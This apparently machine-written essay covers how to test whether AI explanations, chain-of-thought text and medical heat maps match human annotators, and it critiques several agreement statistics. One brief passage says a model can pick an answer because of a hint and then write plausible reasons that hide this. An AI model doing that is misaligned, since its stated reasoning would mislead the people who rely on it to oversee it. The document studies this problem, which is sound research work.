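*RFEval* (2026) inserted flawed reasoning and had graduate students judge which answer the model's text then supported and whether it pointed out the flaw. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) had four people judge whether linked parts of a robot's reasoning were consistent. *SpatialChain* (2026) had annotators rate reasoning about where objects are in an image. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) had three graduate students check a language model's claims about patients against interview transcripts.

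| What people judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| Which answer the text supports (*RFEval*) | kappa 0.92 |
| Whether the text points out a planted flaw (*RFEval*) | kappa 0.70 |
| Whether an inference about a patient is correct (*PTSD Severity Estimation*) | alpha 0.58 |
| Whether two parts of a robot's reasoning are consistent, for one type of link (*Vision-Language-Action Models*) | kappa 0.53 |
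| Whether reasoning about an image is faithful (*SpatialChain*) | 0.44 |
| Whether a patient's words support a claim (*PTSD Severity Estimation*) | alpha 0.42 |
| Whether a claim over- or understates severity (*PTSD Severity Estimation*) | alpha 0.04 |

People agreed most on narrow questions they could answer from the text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also reports strong agreement among three annotators on whether a model's final answer matched its reasoning. But none of these judgements required knowing how the model reached its answer. A model could choose an answer because of a hint, then write consistent and well-supported reasons for it.

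*SpatialChain* also repeats the mistake of assuming that no rater can agree with people more than people agree with each other. A language model's ratings agreed more with individual annotators (0.49) than the annotators agreed with each other (0.44), and more still with the annotators' consensus (0.57).

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reply to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement. They accept that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning process, but argue that unfaithful reasoning leaves visible signs, such as skipped steps or a one-sided defence of the chosen answer. Two experts labelled over 1,000 pieces of reasoning, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97. The experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so these values overstate how well they agreed independently.

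Shen and colleagues then measured how well automatic methods could find the reasoning that the experts had labelled unfaithful. The F1 scores below are for one model's answers to logic questions.

| Method | F1 against the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4% |
| Removing steps to see whether the answer changes | 27.6% |
| Adding mistakes to see whether the answer changes | 47.9% |
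| Language model that reads the reasoning | 77.7% |

They conclude that language models are the best detectors of unfaithful reasoning. However, the language model judged the same text as the experts, so it could agree with them by relying on the same signs, even if those signs don't reveal the process of the model that wrote the text. The tests that changed the reasoning at least measured something about that model's behaviour. Their low scores could reflect weaknesses in the tests, the experts' labels or both.

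A better check is to compare people's judgements with an experiment on the model. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people 50 multiple-choice questions about reasoning on simple maths problems. Each question showed a sentence from the reasoning and four earlier sentences. Participants had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal would change what the model wrote at that point. The researchers had already found the answer by removing each earlier sentence and rerunning the model.

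Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 10 of them. Random guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time. Here, strong agreement between people was at best a weak sign that they had understood the model.

The experiment may underestimate how well people follow the important steps. In the paper's illustration, the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that sentence changes what the model writes next, but probably not its answer to the maths problem. A sentence that states a key fact might not count as influential if the model can find the same fact elsewhere.

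Du and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring each step's effect on the final answer. In one solution, the model checked its work in two sentences that look about equally important. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

They tested whether language models, rather than people, could identify consequential steps from the text. Even after training on this task, and on problems similar to the training data, the models' areas under the precision-recall curve were only 0.065 to 0.10 for solutions with correct answers and 0.28 to 0.30 for those with incorrect ones. Random variation between repeated runs of the model, not disagreement between annotators, set a ceiling of between 0.5 and 0.65 in both cases. A score near that ceiling would therefore have been evidence that the text reveals which steps mattered to the model.

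## How should such a study be designed, and what may it claim?

In a fair study, researchers score the explanation and the annotators the same way and decide in advance how small a gap between their scores would count as a match. Such a study can show that an explanation overlaps with experts' annotations about as much as those annotations overlap with one another, but not that the explanation is faithful.

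### The steps

Suppose researchers want to know whether heat maps from a tumour classifier highlight the tissue that pathologists would mark. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the measure and the acceptable gap before collecting any annotations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, also recommends stating claims about explanations in advance. If the heat map needs a threshold, tune it on images that are not in the test.
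2. Recruit at least four pathologists, from more than one hospital if the claim is meant to cover pathologists in general.
3. Give them written criteria. These should state whether to mark all the evidence or only enough to justify the diagnosis, and where to draw a blurred border. Try the criteria on practice cases and revise them before the test begins.
4. Have each pathologist mark every case alone, without seeing the model's prediction, the heat map or a colleague's marks. Keep these original marks even if the pathologists later discuss them.
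5. Have each pathologist repeat about a fifth of the cases some weeks later, in a new order.
6. Compare the pathologists with one another, then compare the heat map with the same pathologists.
7. Calculate how uncertain the gap is, and check it against the gap chosen in step 1.

The repeat readings help explain the disagreement. Suppose the pathologists have a mean Dice of 0.58 with one another. If their agreement with their own earlier marks is only 0.60, most of the disagreement comes from their own inconsistency. If it is 0.85, they differ mainly in their criteria or drawing habits.

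### Comparing like with like

The numbers in this example are invented. Three pathologists, A, B and C, mark the evidence for a tumour. The Dice coefficient is 0.62 between A and B, 0.58 between A and C, and 0.54 between B and C, with a mean of 0.58. The heat map scores 0.55 against A, 0.52 against B and 0.49 against C, with a mean of 0.52. It scores 0.60 against the pathologists' majority vote.

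The 0.60 measures the heat map's agreement with a majority vote, while the 0.58 measures agreement between individual pathologists, so comparing them doesn't show that the heat map does better than pathologists. To illustrate how much this matters, the example can be simplified to a single image divided into small cells. Each pathologist marks 100 cells, the heat map keeps 100, and all three pathologists mark the same 40. The majority vote then contains 94 cells.

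The vote drops 72 cells that only one pathologist marked. The heat map had missed 62 of them, so dropping them raises its score. The vote raises the pathologists' scores even more, to 0.82, 0.78 and 0.74. These scores are too high, since each pathologist's own marks helped decide the vote, but they show that the heat map's score of 0.60 is not better than human.

The fair comparison is 0.52 with 0.58, because both numbers are averages over individual pathologists. The heat map overlaps with the pathologists about 10% less than they overlap with one another. Researchers can also put the heat map in each pathologist's place and compare both with the other two:

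| Pathologist replaced | Pathologist's mean Dice with the other two | Heat map's mean Dice with the same two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.505 | −0.095 |
| B | 0.580 | 0.520 | −0.060 |
| C | 0.560 | 0.535 | −0.025 |

The heat map is almost as close to A and B as C is, but it would be a poor substitute for A. Reporting only the mean gap of 0.06 would hide this.

### Leaving one annotator out

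Researchers who want to score against a consensus can use leave-one-out references. They remove one annotator, merge the marks of the rest, and score both the removed annotator and the heat map against the result, so that no annotator is scored against a reference containing their own marks. They repeat this for every annotator and average the scores.

With three annotators, only two remain, and they tie wherever they disagree. The researchers have to keep either the cells that both marked or the cells that either marked. In the single-image example, the choice changes the conclusion:

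| Two-person reference | Mean Dice, pathologist left out | Mean Dice, heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that both marked | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Cells that either marked | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The heat map nearly equals the pathologists under the stricter rule but is 0.09 behind under the looser one. Adding a fourth pathologist solves the problem, because each is then scored against the other three, and a yes-or-no vote among three cannot tie. The heat map must also be scored against these three-person votes, because using all four pathologists would give it a less noisy reference than theirs.

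### How certain is the gap?

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the gap with a bootstrap. They draw a new set of cases at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. If some patients contributed several images, they should draw patients instead of images, because images of the same tumour resemble one another.

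This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of cases. A claim about other pathologists requires drawing the pathologists at random too. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) mentions the pigeonhole bootstrap, which redraws cases and annotators independently. It works badly with three pathologists. Of the 27 ways to draw three names with repeats, only 6 include all three people, and 3 contain the same person three times, which leaves no pair to compare. A study with so few annotators should limit its claim to those annotators.

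Accounting for who gave each annotation can increase the amount of data a study needs. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), simulations that tracked annotators across items needed more annotations to find a significant difference between models. The best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

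A small study can also miss a real difference. Suppose the gap between the pathologists and the heat map has a standard deviation of 0.20 across cases. With 30 cases, a mean gap of −0.06 has a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.01. The difference is not statistically significant, but the heat map could still be 0.13 worse.

An equivalence margin prevents this mistake. The researchers choose the largest gap that would not matter in practice, for example 0.05, and have to show that the true gap is smaller. They can claim that the heat map is not meaningfully worse only if the whole interval lies above −0.05, and that it is equivalent only if the whole interval also lies below 0.05.

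| Invented result | Gap (95% interval) | Conclusion with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cases | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | Too uncertain to tell |
| 300 cases | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.04) | Worse than the pathologists, and not shown to be within the margin |
| 300 cases, a better heat map | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.00) | Equivalent |

The researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to pass.

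### More cases or more annotators?

The evidence appears to conflict on whether a fixed annotation budget should go toward more items or more responses per item. Homan and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models, using distributions fitted to real ratings of offensive and toxic text. For many common measures, 5 to 10 responses per item were not enough for a reliable comparison. When the total number of responses was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than collecting fewer on more items. They also cite a 2014 study that recommends collecting training data with one response per item, on as many items as possible.

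In simulations reported in *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that three annotations per item used the budget most efficiently. Larger panels helped only modestly, and adding items helped more. When a language model was more accurate than the human annotators, their test detected this 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200.

Omar and colleagues simulated items with one right answer, which a few annotators can usually identify. Homan and colleagues instead treat the whole spread of responses as the truth, and estimating that spread takes many responses. A study of whether heat maps match the consensus should therefore favour more cases over more annotators, and a study of whether they reflect the full range of views should favour more annotators.

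The annotators' number also matters because each one has lasting habits. If K annotators all mark the same N cases, the variance of a heat map's average score is

variance = case variance / N + annotator variance / K + remaining variance / (N × K)

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 between cases, 0.04 between annotators and 0.10 for everything else, and the researchers can afford 600 annotations:

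| Annotators | Cases | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.023 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.029 |

Six annotators do best with these invented values, but any number from three to twelve is nearly as good. With only three annotators, the standard error could never fall below 0.04/√3, or 0.023, however many cases they marked. A pilot study could supply real values for the formula.

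Researchers can also rotate annotators from a larger pool, so that each case gets three annotations but not always from the same three people. This spreads the effect of individual habits over more annotators without reducing the number of cases.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out idea into a formal test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators, because with two there is no group to represent, and usually 50 to 100 items. The test works like this:

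1. Leave out one annotator and measure, on each item, how well the model and that annotator each match the rest.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

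The same procedure could test a heat map, using Dice to measure how well two sets of marks match. Comparing the heat map's score with each pathologist's score on every case would remove the effect of tumour size.

A model can pass the test without being as good as a person. The allowance, ε, reflects how much cheaper the model is, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With ε at 0.2 and enough cases, a heat map could pass even if it beat a pathologist on 40% of cases, lost on 55% and tied on the rest. It is reasonable to accept a slightly worse annotator to save an expert's time, but that does not justify calling the heat map expert-level. A study of explanations should set ε to zero or justify another value by the explanation's purpose.

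The test also counts wins regardless of size, which can favour an annotator that gives the usual answer every time. On ratings of text summaries, one language model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, but the model had the highest average chance of doing at least as well as a human annotator. For one of the qualities rated, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and this model also gave it unusually often. A heat map that always marked the centre of the image might succeed in the same way, so researchers should include such a map in the test for comparison.

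Calderon and colleagues also warn that any model looks good when compared with weak annotators. They ask researchers to describe the annotators and report how well they agree. Results can differ between features. On images of skin lesions, the language models passed for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so an explanation that names visual patterns needs a separate test for each pattern.

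Omar and colleagues say the original test requires the same annotators to label every item. Their AltRA-Test allows a rotating pool of annotators. It takes three human annotations of each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth.

In the pathology example, replacing one pathologist with the heat map leaves two pairs that include the map and one that doesn't. With mean Dice as the measure, agreement would fall from 0.58 to (0.52 + 0.52 + 0.58)/3 = 0.54. The permitted loss is a tenth of 1 − 0.58, or 0.042. The heat map's loss of 0.04 is just within that limit, so only a very large study could show that the map passes.

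Omar and colleagues checked their test on a set of photographs with known labels. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement, even a model that answered at random could pass when the annotators' agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

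### How researchers check explanations now

Few studies come close to this design. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 124 studies of explanations in medical imaging and reports that only 10 (8%) used human-centred validation. That figure may be too high, because the review elsewhere gives 10 as the number of studies with any formal evaluation of explanations, and it describes only two of those as involving users. The others mostly hid parts of the image or calculated accuracy and overlap.

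Other reviews report much higher percentages, partly because they count different things:

| Review | Studies | What the review counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayaz and colleagues | 124 | Human-centred validation | 8% |
| *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* | 371 | Validation by experts or users | 28% |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | 61 | Review of explanations by clinicians | 46% |
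| The same dental review | 61 | Formal comparison, such as overlap with annotated regions | 10% |

The dental review shows how much the definition matters. Clinicians looked at the explanations in 28 studies, but only six studies formally compared them with something like an annotated region. Measured comparison therefore remains rare, even in fields where human review is fairly common.

Even a study that reports agreement statistics can compare the wrong things. In *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, Triqui and Kaid-Slimane (2026) trained a model to distinguish two categories of breast density on mammograms. Two radiologists rated each of 100 Grad-CAM maps from the model as fully aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the relevant tissue. The paper reports a kappa of 0.82 between the radiologists and 0.85 between the model and their consensus, and presents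 the model's explanations as consistent with the variation between radiologists.

The 0.82 measures how closely two radiologists agreed when they independently rated the same heat maps. It doesn't show how well the maps matched the tissue, since the radiologists could have agreed perfectly that most maps were bad. Their consensus ratings are a more direct measure of that match, with 54 maps rated fully aligned, 31 partially aligned and 15 misaligned.

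The kappa of 0.85 is harder to interpret because kappa needs two sets of ratings, and Triqui and Kaid-Slimane don't explain what they used as the rating for the model or its map. If they had assigned every map a rating of full alignment, those ratings would have matched the consensus in 54% of cases, with a kappa of zero, but they report 87% exact agreement.

The classifier's accuracy on breast density was also 87%, but that accuracy would give a kappa of only 0.74 if the two categories were equally common. On the three-point alignment scale, 87% agreement is consistent with a weighted kappa of about 0.83 to 0.88 if the other 13% of ratings differed by one step. The kappa of 0.85 may therefore measure agreement between two sets of ratings of the maps, but the source of one set is unknown.

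The two kappas therefore do not support the conclusion that the heat maps perform like a radiologist. Triqui and Kaid-Slimane also compare the 0.85 with published kappas for radiologists who classified breast density, which is a third task. For a like-for-like comparison, the radiologists would have to mark the relevant tissue before seeing the maps.

### What each result permits

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose testing explanations in sequence. The first test is for consistency, meaning that small changes to the image don't change the explanation much. The second is for plausibility, and the third is for faithfulness, which the researchers call fidelity. Only explanations that pass all three would go on to a study of whether they help doctors.

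The researchers tried the first three tests on heat maps for 150 synthetic mammograms. Changing the simulated radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heat maps, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. An overlap score from one version of each image would have missed this. Because the researchers had placed the lesions themselves, they knew the true locations without asking annotators.

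The sequence saves doctors' time, but testing plausibility before faithfulness could discard useful explanations. A heat map that exposes a shortcut, such as the metal marker described earlier, could fail the plausibility test before anyone tests its faithfulness. Researchers looking for shortcuts should test faithfulness regardless of the plausibility score.

The claims below therefore need different evidence, and a stronger score on one does not earn another.

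| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Overlaps with these experts as much as they overlap with one another" | The same measure, cases and kind of reference for both, with the gap inside a margin chosen in advance |
| "Overlaps with experts in general as much as they overlap with one another" | The same result with more annotators, from several institutions, and an interval that allows for the choice of annotators |
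| "Responds to the evidence in this image" | A clearly better score than a fixed central map or a map made for another image |
| "Closer to the consensus than a typical expert" | A higher score than the experts on leave-one-out references, with an interval entirely above zero |
| "Marks the finding more accurately than experts" | An independent record of where the finding is, such as a same-day CT scan or a synthetic image |
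| "Helps doctors" | Better or faster decisions with the explanation than with the model's prediction alone |
| "Faithful" | Experiments on the model, such as deleting the highlighted evidence, randomising the model's weights or planting a known shortcut |

A claim of faithfulness should also name the model, the task and the tests.
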